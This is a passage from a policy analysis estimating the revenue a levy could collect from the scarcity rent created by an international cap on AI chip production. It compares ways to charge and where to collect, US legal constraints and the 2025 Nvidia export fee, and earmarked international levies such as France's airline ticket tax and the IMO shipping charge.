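| Buyers' total spending | $283 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |
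| Cost of production, with normal profit | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Existing rent on the remaining chips | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Scarcity rent added by the cap | $83 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion |

In the middle case, buyers spend as much as before and get half as much for it. In the high case, they spend twice as much as before. That may be possible, since Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, according to *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the whole market grew as fast, buyers would already be planning to spend $700 billion.

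Most of the extra money would come from American companies. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The cap could leave the chip industry worse off even without a tax. The industry would lose $100 billion of existing rent on the chips it could no longer sell. In the low case, it would gain only $83 billion from scarcity, so a levy would take money from firms that the cap had already made poorer. The gain and loss are equal at an elasticity of about 1.7. At lower elasticities, producers as a group come out ahead, and a tax could take part of their gain without leaving them worse off than before the cap.

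### From rent to revenue

No government could collect the whole $200 billion of the middle case.

Costs would fall by less than half. Nvidia spends about $37 billion a year on research and other running costs. If that spending stayed level, the remaining chips would have to cover about $18 billion more than if it halved. Foundries and memory makers would have idle factories to pay for. Nvidia has also committed to buying a great deal from them. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and now equal more than three years of its production costs at the current rate. Under a cap, someone would have to bear the cost of contracts for chips that could no longer legally be made. The estimate allows $40 billion a year for all of this, so that factories stay open and companies keep designing new chips.

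Some chips would escape the levy, but smuggling in its present form would cost little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the 20 million that it estimates companies had sold worldwide by then. The smugglers' suppliers also bought those chips from Nvidia in the ordinary way, so a tax collected at the factory would have covered them.

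Unrecorded production would cost more, and so would production in a country outside the treaty. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. But Huawei already makes chips in China outside TSMC's supply chain, and they made up about 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's total. Buyers could also turn to gaming cards and ordinary processors if the cap did not include them. Higher prices would make all these routes more attractive, so the estimate deducts a guessed 5% of the rent in the low case, 10% in the middle case and 20% in the high case.

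A tax on profit would lose more revenue to avoidance than a tax on each chip. Multinational companies can shift profit to low-tax countries through transfer prices, the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory, wherever the profit is reported, so the revenue estimate in this section assumes a charge on computing power rather than profit.

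Governments would also have to leave a margin to avoid setting the tax too high. The estimate uses 60%, which is within the range estimated for the American tax on CFCs in 1994.

Finally, some of the money would have reached governments anyway through taxes on company profits. The US federal rate is 21%, so if companies could deduct the levy as a business cost, their ordinary tax bills would fall by about a fifth of the levy. An international fund might receive the full levy, but national governments would collect less profit tax.

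| Billions of dollars a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity rent added by the cap | 83 | 200 | 600 |
| After higher unit costs and idle factories | 43 | 160 | 560 |
| After untaxed chips and substitutes | 41 | 144 | 448 |
| Levy revenue, at 60% of what is left | 25 | 86 | 269 |
| After lost corporate tax | 19 | 68 | 212 |

In the middle case, about a third of the rent becomes new public money. But with or without a levy, treasuries would lose up to $21 billion a year in tax on the existing rent from chips that would no longer be sold.

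The scenarios leave out two large gains that a tax on chip sales would miss. The first goes to owners of installed chips. If sales grow on trend through 2026, companies will have bought about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If all of these chips were as good as new, doubling the price from $9,000 each would add nearly $500 billion to their value. Many are not, but even half that sum is more than a year of scarcity rent.

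The second gain goes to companies that make chips for their own use. If Google's computing power were worth as much to a buyer as Nvidia's, the price Google pays Broadcom for a TPU would be far below the chip's value, and a cap would widen the gap. Valuing every designer's output at Nvidia's price would raise the size of the market from $400 billion to about $530 billion and the middle estimate of the scarcity rent from $200 billion to about $270 billion. A levy set as a percentage of the purchase price would miss most of the extra value, which would appear later as profit on Google's cloud services. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would apply equally to Google and its competitors.

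### Why the revenue would swing

Scarcity rent is the difference between the capped and uncapped prices, so a change in the capped price changes the rent by a larger percentage. In the middle case, if demand dropped by 30% after an AI company failed or a treaty banned the largest training runs, the price would fall from twice the uncapped level to 1.4 times. The scarcity rent would fall by 60%, from $200 billion to $80 billion. If demand halved, the cap would no longer restrict anyone and the rent would fall to zero.

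Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, currently appears to be growing much faster than supply. If the cap stayed fixed for a year in which an uncapped market would have grown to 2.5 times as much computing power and 75% more revenue, it would allow only a fifth of potential output instead of half. With an elasticity of 1, the scarcity rent would rise from $200 billion to $560 billion. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives $3.4 trillion, which no one would pay. That figure mostly shows how badly the formula works for deep cuts.

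The rent would also depend on whether buyers expected the treaty to last. They value a new chip for the computing it will do over several years, and the shortage in the first year of a cap would be modest. With 53 million H100-equivalents installed, a year of capped sales would bring the world's total to about 75 million, compared with 98 million if sales had continued at the late-2026 rate. That is 23% less, and at an elasticity of 1 it would raise the cost of renting a chip by about 30%. A company would pay double for a new chip only if it expected the shortage to last and deepen. If it expected the treaty to collapse within two years, it would offer far less, so a fund that depended on the levy would have little money in the years when the treaty was weakest.

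The rent might shrink over time as buyers adapt by writing more efficient software, keeping old chips running and dropping the least valuable uses. If the elasticity rose from 0.5 in the first years to 2 later, the same cap in the same market would yield $83 billion of scarcity rent instead of $600 billion.

Better chips could raise or lower the price of a permitted unit of computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of raw power did about 1.8 times as much useful work. A cap on raw power would not stop such gains. They would raise the price of a permitted unit by about a third if *e* is 2, because buyers would find many uses for the extra work, but lower it by more than 40% if *e* is 0.5, because the same needs would take fewer chips.

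### Compared with existing funds

Even the low estimate is large compared with what international bodies usually receive. The table's figures for funds and organisations are rounded yearly averages of recent budgets or donors' pledges.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol | 0.3 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, regular budget | 0.5 |
| Green Climate Fund | 3 |
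| United Nations, regular budget | 3.5 |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | 5 |
| World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, donor contributions | 8 |
| **Chip levy, low case** | **19** |
| **Chip levy, middle case** | **68** |
| **Chip levy, high case** | **212** |

Revenue in the low case would nearly equal all six combined. One year of it would pay for the Multilateral Fund for about 60 years. An inspectorate on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency would take less than 3% of it, and could probably still be funded in a very bad year for chip prices. Large yearly payments to states would be much less secure. If a treaty promised states $60 billion a year based on the middle case, and the low case turned out to be right, revenue would fall two-thirds short.

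## Which charge would collect it, and which government could impose it?

Governments could collect the scarcity rent through a fixed charge on each chip or unit of computing power, a percentage tax on the price, an auction of quotas, a levy on producers' profits, or a public reserve that buys the capped chips and resells them. Any of these could raise most of the money if many companies competed to sell chips, but with one dominant seller, some would raise far more than others. A charge on computing power would probably be the hardest to avoid if it were collected at the packaging plants that join each processor to its memory and test it. Taiwan does most of this work for leading AI chips, while most of the profit goes to American companies, so neither government could easily take the money without the other's consent.

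### Five ways to charge

A fixed charge, or excise, is the simplest, because inspectors only have to count. But a charge per chip would reward designers for making bigger chips. If one large chip does the work of four small ones, a charge of $20,000 per chip would come to $80,000 for the four small chips but only $20,000 for the large one.

Charging for computing power avoids this, and American trade rules already have a way to measure it. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation in the Federal Register, scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. In the middle revenue estimate, a levy raised $86 billion from about 22 million H100-equivalents, or $3,900 each, which is 25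 cents a point. The score measures theoretical speed, so designers would have a reason to spend more on memory and networking, which make a chip more useful without raising its tax.

A percentage tax adjusts automatically to demand. In the invented market, where the cap holds the price at $40,000, a 50% tax takes $20,000 a chip. If demand weakened and the price fell to $20,000, the tax would fall to $10,000. It would then take the whole rent, but sellers would still cover their costs and use their full quotas. With the same weaker demand, a fixed charge of $20,000 a chip would halve sales.

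A 50% tax also works better than a fixed charge on a dominant firm, because it takes half of any price increase and so makes holding back chips less profitable. A single seller at the cap earns only $20,000 of extra revenue from its last chip. The 50% tax leaves the firm $10,000, which just covers the chip's cost, so it still sells all 5 million chips and the government collects $100 billion. With a fixed charge of $20,000 per chip, the firm would cut sales to 3.75 million and the government would collect $75 billion.

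A percentage tax is weak because it relies on sellers to report prices honestly. A firm that invoiced $25,000 for a chip and $15,000 for the software to run it would save $7,500 in tax. The tax would also collect too little on chips that Google and others design for their own use.

A profit levy does not change how much firms produce, and it collects market-power rent along with scarcity rent. Governments have taxed profits in other industries at very high rates, such as Norway's 78% on oil companies. Unlike oil fields, however, a chip designer's patents can move abroad, to Ireland for example. Firms can also reduce their taxable profits by inflating their costs.

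The last option is the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe. If competing makers sold to the reserve at cost, it would keep all $150 billion. A single maker would hold out for a higher price. By renting out chips instead of selling them, the reserve could keep any later rise in their value, and inspectors would know where to find them. But the reserve would need a lot of money up front, and could lose much of it if demand collapsed while its warehouses were full. Officials would also have to decide what to pay for the chips. Ghana's cocoa board, which for decades bought the crop at a fixed price and sold it at the world price, kept so much of the difference that farmers smuggled cocoa into neighbouring countries.

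The table applies each instrument to the invented market, where the rent is $150 billion a year.

| | Competing sellers | One seller |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $20,000 a chip | $100 billion | $75 billion |
| Tax of 50% of the price | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Auction of all the quotas | $150 billion | Little more than the minimum bid |
| Levy of 60% on profit | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Public reserve | $150 billion | $75 billion, if the two sides split the gain |

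### Why an auction needs rivals

An auction finds the size of the rent without anyone having to estimate it. A quota for one chip is worth $30,000 to any firm that can make the chip for $10,000 and sell it for $40,000. If quotas sold for $25,000, every bidder could still make $5,000 a chip and would want more quotas, so the price would rise to $30,000. The auction would raise $150 billion, the same as an excise of $30,000. The two differ when governments misjudge demand. An excise set too high cuts sales, while in an auction the price of a quota falls instead.

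The auction's revenue depends on competition between bidders. Suppose the leading firm can make a chip for $10,000, but its nearest rivals need $25,000 to make one that does the same work. The rivals will pay up to $15,000 for a quota. The leading firm can win every quota by offering slightly more, so the auction raises about $75 billion. If nobody else can make the chip at all, the leading firm can win the quotas by bidding almost nothing.

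A minimum bid would help, but it affects a single bidder just as an excise does. If the minimum were above $10,000 a quota, the firm would buy fewer quotas than the cap allows. The government could instead offer all 5 million quotas as one lot, for which the firm would pay up to $150 billion rather than go without. But the government would have to be willing to allow no chips at all if the firm refused, and the firm might doubt that it would do so.

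Inviting cloud companies to bid would add bidders but might not raise more revenue. A cloud company with a quota would still need a firm to make the chip. If only one firm could make it, that firm could charge the full $40,000, and the quota would be worth nothing.

Europe's auctions of mobile phone frequencies in 2000 produced very different prices for similar licences. The economist Paul Klemperer, who helped design the British auction, calculated that it raised about €650 per inhabitant. In Switzerland, joint bids and last-minute withdrawals left four bidders for four licences, and the government raised about €20 per inhabitant.

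### Where to collect

| Point of collection | What the government taxes | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Wafers | Label AI chips as something else, or hide wafers |
| Packaging plant | Finished chips and their computing power | Send the parts to a plant outside the treaty |
| Border | Declared value of exports | Understate the price, or sell through a third country |
| Data centre | Installed chips, electricity or receipts | Build elsewhere, or use the chips in-house |

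Very few factories can make leading AI chips, so they are the easiest places to watch. But a wafer, the silicon disc on which a foundry prints dozens of chips, leaves the factory before anyone knows how many of its chips work. The wafer's price also covers only the foundry's share, so in the invented supply chain, a percentage tax at this point would apply to $5,000 of a $40,000 chip.

At the packaging plant, a tester can measure what each chip can do, and the maker can give it a serial number. Packaging needs less specialised equipment than fabrication, so a firm could more easily move it to a country outside the treaty. Inspectors could guard against that by comparing the wafers that left the factory with the chips that reached a registered packaging plant, and charging the foundry for any missing.

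An export charge misses every chip that stays in the country where it was made. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, warns that a charge on sales to one country also encourages firms to sell through middlemen in other countries. Customers can also rent computing time on chips abroad instead of importing them. To track this, American licence rules for chip sales to China require exporters to list remote users, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

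A charge on data centres is the only one of the four that could apply to chips companies already own. But data centres are spread across many countries, and a country that charged alone would lose chips to the others. Suppose the United States, which buys 72% of the chips in the invented market, starts charging $20,000 for each. Other countries charge nothing and have the same range of uses for chips, on a smaller scale. Sellers would move chips abroad until they earned the same per chip everywhere. The price would rise to $45,600 in the United States, including the charge, and fall to $25,600 elsewhere. American buyers would get about 2.6 million chips instead of 3.6 million, and the US government would collect $52 billion.

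### Who has the power to tax

Taiwan could collect nearly all of the money at a few factories under its own law, whether or not it could sign the treaty. But most of the money would come from American companies, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. Washington has also shown that it will use tariffs to pressure chipmaking allies. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports that the Trump administration is threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expand production in the United States.

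The United States can tax its own companies' profits and the data centres on its territory, but it currently taxes both lightly. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. South Korea could also claim part of the rent by taxing memory, and the Netherlands could do so by taxing lithography machines.

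If each state set its own charge, the total could exceed the rent. If the United States charged $15,000 a chip, Taiwan $10,000 and South Korea $10,000, each rate would be moderate by itself, but the total of $35,000 would exceed the rent and reduce sales. A treaty would therefore have to set a total rate and decide how to divide the proceeds.

No world tax authority exists to impose such a charge. UN members are negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation, with a final text due in 2027. An early protocol is meant to cover income from cross-border services, which might include cloud computing. The United States left the talks in February 2025, so the convention is unlikely to bind the country where most of the rent would arise.

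Trade law would limit how states could design a chip levy. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid limits on exports but allow taxes on them, although China gave up most of its right to tax exports when it joined. A cap on total production might be lawful where national limits on exports were not. The United States, the European Union, China, Taiwan, South Korea and others have promised in the Information Technology Agreement to charge no tariffs on most chips and computers. An internal tax is legally safer because a state may tax an imported server as much as it taxes the same chips made at home. In 1987 a trade panel accepted an American tax of this kind on imports made with taxed chemicals, and Congress later used the same design to tax CFCs.

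States can also invoke an exception for essential security interests. The rules are weaker in practice because a state that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

### Washington's cut of chip sales to China

The United States has already tried to charge a dominant chipmaker for permission to sell. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street estimate that this would bring in about $2 billion. According to Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, has since told two congressional committees that the company paid nothing. Nvidia argued that the Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act both forbid such fees.

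In December 2025, President Trump announced a second deal, covering Nvidia's more powerful H200. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang then accepted 25%. Nvidia was the only bidder, so the rate was set by negotiation rather than by auction. Huang also said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same fee on its newer Blackwell chips. A quota under a global cap would be a similar kind of permission, and Nvidia would probably pay for it too if the alternative were no sales.

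The 25% fee is an import tariff, even though the chips are bound for China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but a Commerce Department rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go on to China, and the government collects the tariff when they arrive for testing. American customs normally refunds duty on re-exported goods, but the proclamation bars refunds on these chips. It exempts chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, and covers only two narrow bands of performance. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the tariff and the new export rule.

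The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains why this arrangement might be illegal. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. A charge on chips that enter the country only for testing may not fit that purpose. The Export Control Reform Act bars fees "in connection with" applications for export licences. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

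The courts may never rule on the fee. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if it lost the fee. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to ask for company records.

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to China. If Nvidia delivered them all at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the tariff would bring in about $4.4 billion. Actual sales also depend on Beijing, which was reportedly considering its own restrictions on foreign AI chips when James covered the deal for Tom's Hardware.

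### What the Constitution would allow

A chip levy could avoid the ban on export taxes by treating all chips alike. The Supreme Court has held that the ban does not cover a general tax on all property, as long as the tax does not fall on goods because they are being exported. In 1904, it upheld a tax on the makers of "filled" cheese, in which another fat replaced the butterfat, even when they had made the cheese for foreign orders. A uniform charge on every chip packaged in Arizona would probably be lawful for the same reason.

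An exemption for American buyers would put that at risk. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a tax on all producers combined with a subsidy for domestic sales has the same effect as an export tax. The ban would not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country, since they never leave an American state. Congress could still tax an American designer's income from them.

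The government may also charge exporters for services it provides, but the fee has to match their use of the service. A fee that covered the cost of tracking each chip might qualify, but one that rose with the chip's price probably would not. The government could therefore more easily charge exporters for inspections than collect their scarcity rents.

A president could not do much of this alone. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Section 232 does, but it covers only imports. If the United States issued quotas as export licences, selling them would conflict with the ban on licence fees unless Congress changed the law. In 1989, Hembra gave the Senate much the same warning about auctioning CFC rights.

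### Tariffs and taxes now on the table

The 25% tariff was the first phase of a plan. The proclamation proposes broader chip tariffs once trade talks end, with reductions for companies that invest in American production. The Commerce Department was due to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, to help the president decide whether to change the tariff, but it had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the policy as "if you build here, you don't pay" (International Business Times, 2026, *Lutnick Confirms Trump Admin Is Working On Tariffs On Key Industry*). Such a tariff raises less money as more companies move production to America. Under a global cap it would also be wasteful, because companies would build new factories in America while existing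 ones in Asia stood idle.

Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI. Two are taxes on chips or computer equipment, and none is an auction of production quotas. Most of the main proposals in Congress would tax the companies that run data centres or sell AI, and would spend the money in the United States.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants a tax on the gross receipts of data centres at a "low single-digit rate". *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, also covers companies that use their own data centres and so have no sales to tax. It would estimate the largest operators' receipts as their costs plus a profit margin, and tax the higher of that estimate and their actual receipts. For example, if a data centre cost $10 billion and the rules counted a fifth of that each year, its annual costs would be $3 billion after adding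 $1 billion for wages, power and rent. A 20% margin would bring its estimated receipts to $3.6 billion, and a 3% tax would raise $108 million.

A chip levy could use the same method to value chips that Google or Amazon makes for itself. The method would work less well for chips bought before a cap, because their original cost would not reflect their higher value. Wyden's plan would also reduce the tax for most data centres that contain equipment from before 2024.

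Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts as another leading advocate of taxing the industry. Ideas among progressives include taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use. Either would collect some of the rent from installed chips, but a token tax would charge the same per token for cheap and expensive models.

Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would collect shares instead of money. It would require AI companies to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of each company, so a firm with a billion shares would have to issue another billion. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including sales of chips for AI data centres, so it would apply to Nvidia. Half of any scarcity rent that Nvidia kept would then belong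 to the public.

This share requirement would collect rent much as a 50% profit tax would, and it need not reduce output. It would also give the government shareholder votes, which an independent commission would use to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. TSMC probably also sells enough AI chips to qualify, but Congress has no obvious way to make a Taiwanese company issue shares. Trump, too, has said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

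### Which objections survive a cap

The best-known case against taxing computing power is *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It argues that a tax would make AI more expensive, so fewer firms would adopt it and productivity would grow more slowly. This is a good objection to a tax in an open market. Under a binding cap, a moderate levy comes mainly out of the sellers' rent, so the objection applies instead to the cap itself, or to a levy set too high.

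ITIF also warns that a tax would drive investment abroad, to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. A cap would not prevent this if only one country imposed the tax. In the example of an American charge on data centres, a million chips a year went to other countries. But if the levy applied to every chip at the packaging plant, companies could not avoid it by moving their data centres. An industry study that Stan describes estimated that extending the 25% tariff to American data centres would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Some of these losses would come from companies building elsewhere, which a levy on every chip would give them no reason to do.

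The rest of ITIF's case concerns jobs. It estimates that AI puts at most 8% of jobs at high risk, and that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Ramzanali is more worried, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. The case for taxing the scarcity rent on capped chips does not depend on whether AI replaces workers, so neither view settles whether to tax them.

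The Tax Policy Center's objections to the China deal are stronger. It argued that the charge would encourage smuggling and give China another reason to make its own chips. A cap would have both effects even without a levy, but a levy would make cheating more tempting. The Center also feared that companies would use political influence to win exemptions. The January proclamation already exempts seven kinds of use and lets the commerce secretary add more. With a levy of $20,000 a chip, an exemption for 100,000 chips would save a company $2 billion.

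## Have earmarked international levies worked?

Earmarking a charge means reserving its revenue for one purpose. Most international funds, including the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, rely on contributions from governments, but a few have been funded by a levy. The most durable levy pays for damage from oil spills. Oil importers have paid it directly since 1978, though the sums are small and the United States does not take part. France earmarked a tax on airline tickets for global health, but began keeping the revenue itself after almost 19 years. A levy on carbon credits survived, but lost most of its income when the price of credits collapsed. A charge on shipping emissions was meant to raise more than the other three combined, but has raised nothing because the United States and Saudi Arabia led a campaign against it.

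| | Airline ticket levy | Shipping charge | Share of carbon credits | Oil spill funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Passengers, through airlines | Ships that use polluting fuel | Developers of projects that cut emissions | Companies that receive oil by sea |
| Who collects | National governments | An international fund | A UN registry, which keeps 2% of the credits | The funds themselves |
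| Money raised | More than $2 billion | None; forecasts of $10 billion to $13 billion a year | A little over $200 million | Enough to pay more than £700 million in compensation |
| What happened | France ended its earmark in 2025 | States put off adoption in 2025 and again in 2026 | The price collapsed, and donors now provide most of the fund's income | Still running |

### The tax on airline tickets

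Unitaid is an agency that helps poorer countries obtain medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded it in 2006, and France began taxing airline tickets to pay for it. Each participating country taxed passengers under its own law and agreed to pass the proceeds to Unitaid, so the levy was never a global tax (Brookings 2016). It could start quickly because it needed no treaty, but no country had to join.

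Few countries have charged the ticket levy. Thirteen agreed to at its launch, according to Transport & Environment's *Flight tax ready for take-off*, but by Unitaid's own count only ten ever have. Britain and some others paid from their ordinary budgets instead. Even so, solidarity levies have supplied more than two-thirds of Unitaid's budget to date. Ticket levies have brought it over $2 billion since 2011, according to e-mc2.gr's *Coalition set sights on taxing luxury air travel to fund climate action*. At the middle estimate of $68 billion a year, a chip levy would raise that much in 11 days.

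The airline ticket tax did little visible harm to airlines. Leading Group's *Airline ticket levy information sheet* (2023) reports that the tax began at €1 for a short flight from France, and that in 2010 the French Court of Audit found no loss of air traffic or airline jobs.

In March 2025 France raised its tax on air passengers. According to figures from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the rate for an economy ticket within Europe rose from €2.63 to €7.40. The rate for a distant destination rose from €7.51 to €40, and passengers on some private jets now pay €2,100.

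The earmark ended in the same year. Part of the ticket tax, and part of a tax on share trading, had gone to a Solidarity Fund for Development, which financed Unitaid and similar bodies. *Aide publique au développement*, a French Senate report by Husson, Canévet and Daubet (2026), explains that a 2021 reform allowed earmarked taxes to go only to organisations with their own legal personality, which the fund lacked. Parliament could have chosen a recipient that qualified, and in October 2025 the lower house voted to send up to €210 million of the ticket tax to the French Development Agency. A table in that proposal, *Amendement n° I-1496 (Rect)* by Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues (2025), lists the €210 million beside €1.447 billion, apparently the tax's expected yield, so the restored earmark would have covered only about a seventh of the tax.

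The proposal never took effect. Guichet fiscal unique des taxes aéroportuaires' *Notice explicative pour l'établissement de la déclaration pour le « tarif de solidarité »* (2026) sets out the rules for 2026. The first €271 million goes to an agency that finances French transport projects, and the rest goes to the general budget. Passengers still pay the "solidarity" rate, but none of the revenue is reserved for helping other countries.

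In Seville in mid-2025, France and seven other countries, including Kenya, Spain and Barbados, formed a new coalition and promised to work towards levies on premium tickets and private jets. CE Delft's *A fair share from aviation* (2025) assessed several such levies for the international task force behind the idea. Research for the task force puts the potential revenue at up to €78 billion a year if every country took part, which seems very unlikely given the history of the first ticket levy. The airlines' association, IATA (2025), objects that a competitive industry does not make excessive profits. This is a fair point about airlines, which would have to pass most of the tax on to passengers, but it would be a weaker objection from chipmakers earning a scarcity rent.

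### The charge on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, spent years designing a charge that would bypass national treasuries. Its Net-Zero Framework would require ships above 5,000 gross tonnes to use steadily cleaner fuel, measured by the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy, from the fuel's production to its use on board. The framework has two targets. A ship would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the stricter target and the looser one, and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one.

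Suppose a ship running on ordinary fuel emits 10,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. For 2028, the planned first year, the looser target was 4% below the average fuel's emissions and the stricter one was 17% below. The ship would have paid $380 a tonne on the 400 tonnes above the looser target and $100 a tonne on the 1,300 tonnes between the two targets, or $282,000 in total. A flat levy of $100 a tonne, closer to what Pacific island states had wanted, would have cost it $1 million.

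A ship could also cover its excess above the looser target with credits from cleaner ships, which would bring the fund nothing. Transport & Environment's *Impact of the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework* (2025) therefore projected that most of the revenue, about $10 billion a year, would come from the $100 tier. *From compromise to consequence*, a study of the framework's effects on the EU, estimated revenue at $10 billion to $13 billion, compared with $40 billion to $60 billion for a flat levy.

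The money would go into a Net-Zero Fund, which would reward ships that used very clean fuels, pay for projects in developing countries and reduce the effect on vulnerable states. National governments would enforce payment by inspecting ships in port. Williams and Sutton (2025) point out in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* that these inspections would cover ships from countries outside the scheme whenever they called at a participating port. A ship could avoid the charge only by staying on routes between non-participating countries.

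In April 2025, IMO members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. That was well above the two-thirds of votes cast needed for formal adoption. The United States, which had walked out of the April talks, then tried to break up the majority. In August, members of the US cabinet called the plan "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization". In October, days before the adoption vote, they threatened the countries that supported it. *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (National Law Review, 2025) lists the possible penalties, which included closing American ports to those countries' ships, restricting visas for crews, charging extra port fees and imposing sanctions on officials.

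The vote on adoption did not take place because a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, as Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports. If four countries had switched sides, the motion would have tied, so the American threats may well have been decisive. They were not the only cause, since oil exporters had opposed the charge from the start.

Accounts of the next session, in spring 2026, differed. The trade publication gCaptain reported the framework had emerged intact as the only agreed basis for talks. In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, US State Department spokesperson Pigott (2026) said American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate over alternatives without a carbon tax. By December, events seemed to fit the American account better.

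The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the postponed vote but gave the day to its regular committee. By then, several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments fell outside the treaty annex that the framework would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Most countries still supported two targets and a fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The committee nevertheless agreed on the outline of a weaker text, with a single target that would split into two at an unspecified date. Members will negotiate it in April 2027. Ships would first have to comply in 2030, Gao reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

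The outline also includes a proposal from a group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let shipping companies invest in projects to clean up shipping and keep the returns, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that firms could profit from missing their targets under this option. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would go to "bankable projects" and that small island states would be the last to benefit. Chipmakers would have good reason to ask for the same option. If a company could meet a $20,000 charge by putting $20,000 into a research centre it owned, the levy would cost it little and raise no money for anyone else.

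### The share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, got its first income from the carbon market created by a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. A company that cut emissions in a developing country could earn one credit for each tonne and sell it to a rich country or firm that needed to meet a target. The UN registry that issued the credits put 2% of them in the fund's account before giving the company the rest. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt. The World Bank then sold the fund's credits.

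Developers had almost no way to evade the levy, because anyone who refused to pay would have had no credits to sell. But the fund's income depended on the price of those credits. In 2007 the UN climate secretariat expected the levy to raise $80 million to $300 million a year from 2008 to 2012, but it raised roughly $40 million a year. A credit that sold for about €12 in 2009 was worth less than €1 by 2013, after recession had reduced European companies' need for credits, new projects had greatly increased the supply and the EU had restricted which credits it would accept. For a project that cut emissions by a million tonnes, the fund's share fell from about €240,000 to less than €20,000.

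Governments kept the fund going with donations, which soon far exceeded its income from credits. They also kept the levy, and the Paris Agreement's new UN credit market gives the fund 5% of the credits. But countries can avoid the levy by trading emission cuts directly with each other, because they then only have to consider contributing. The United States and the EU had resisted making the levy compulsory on those trades.

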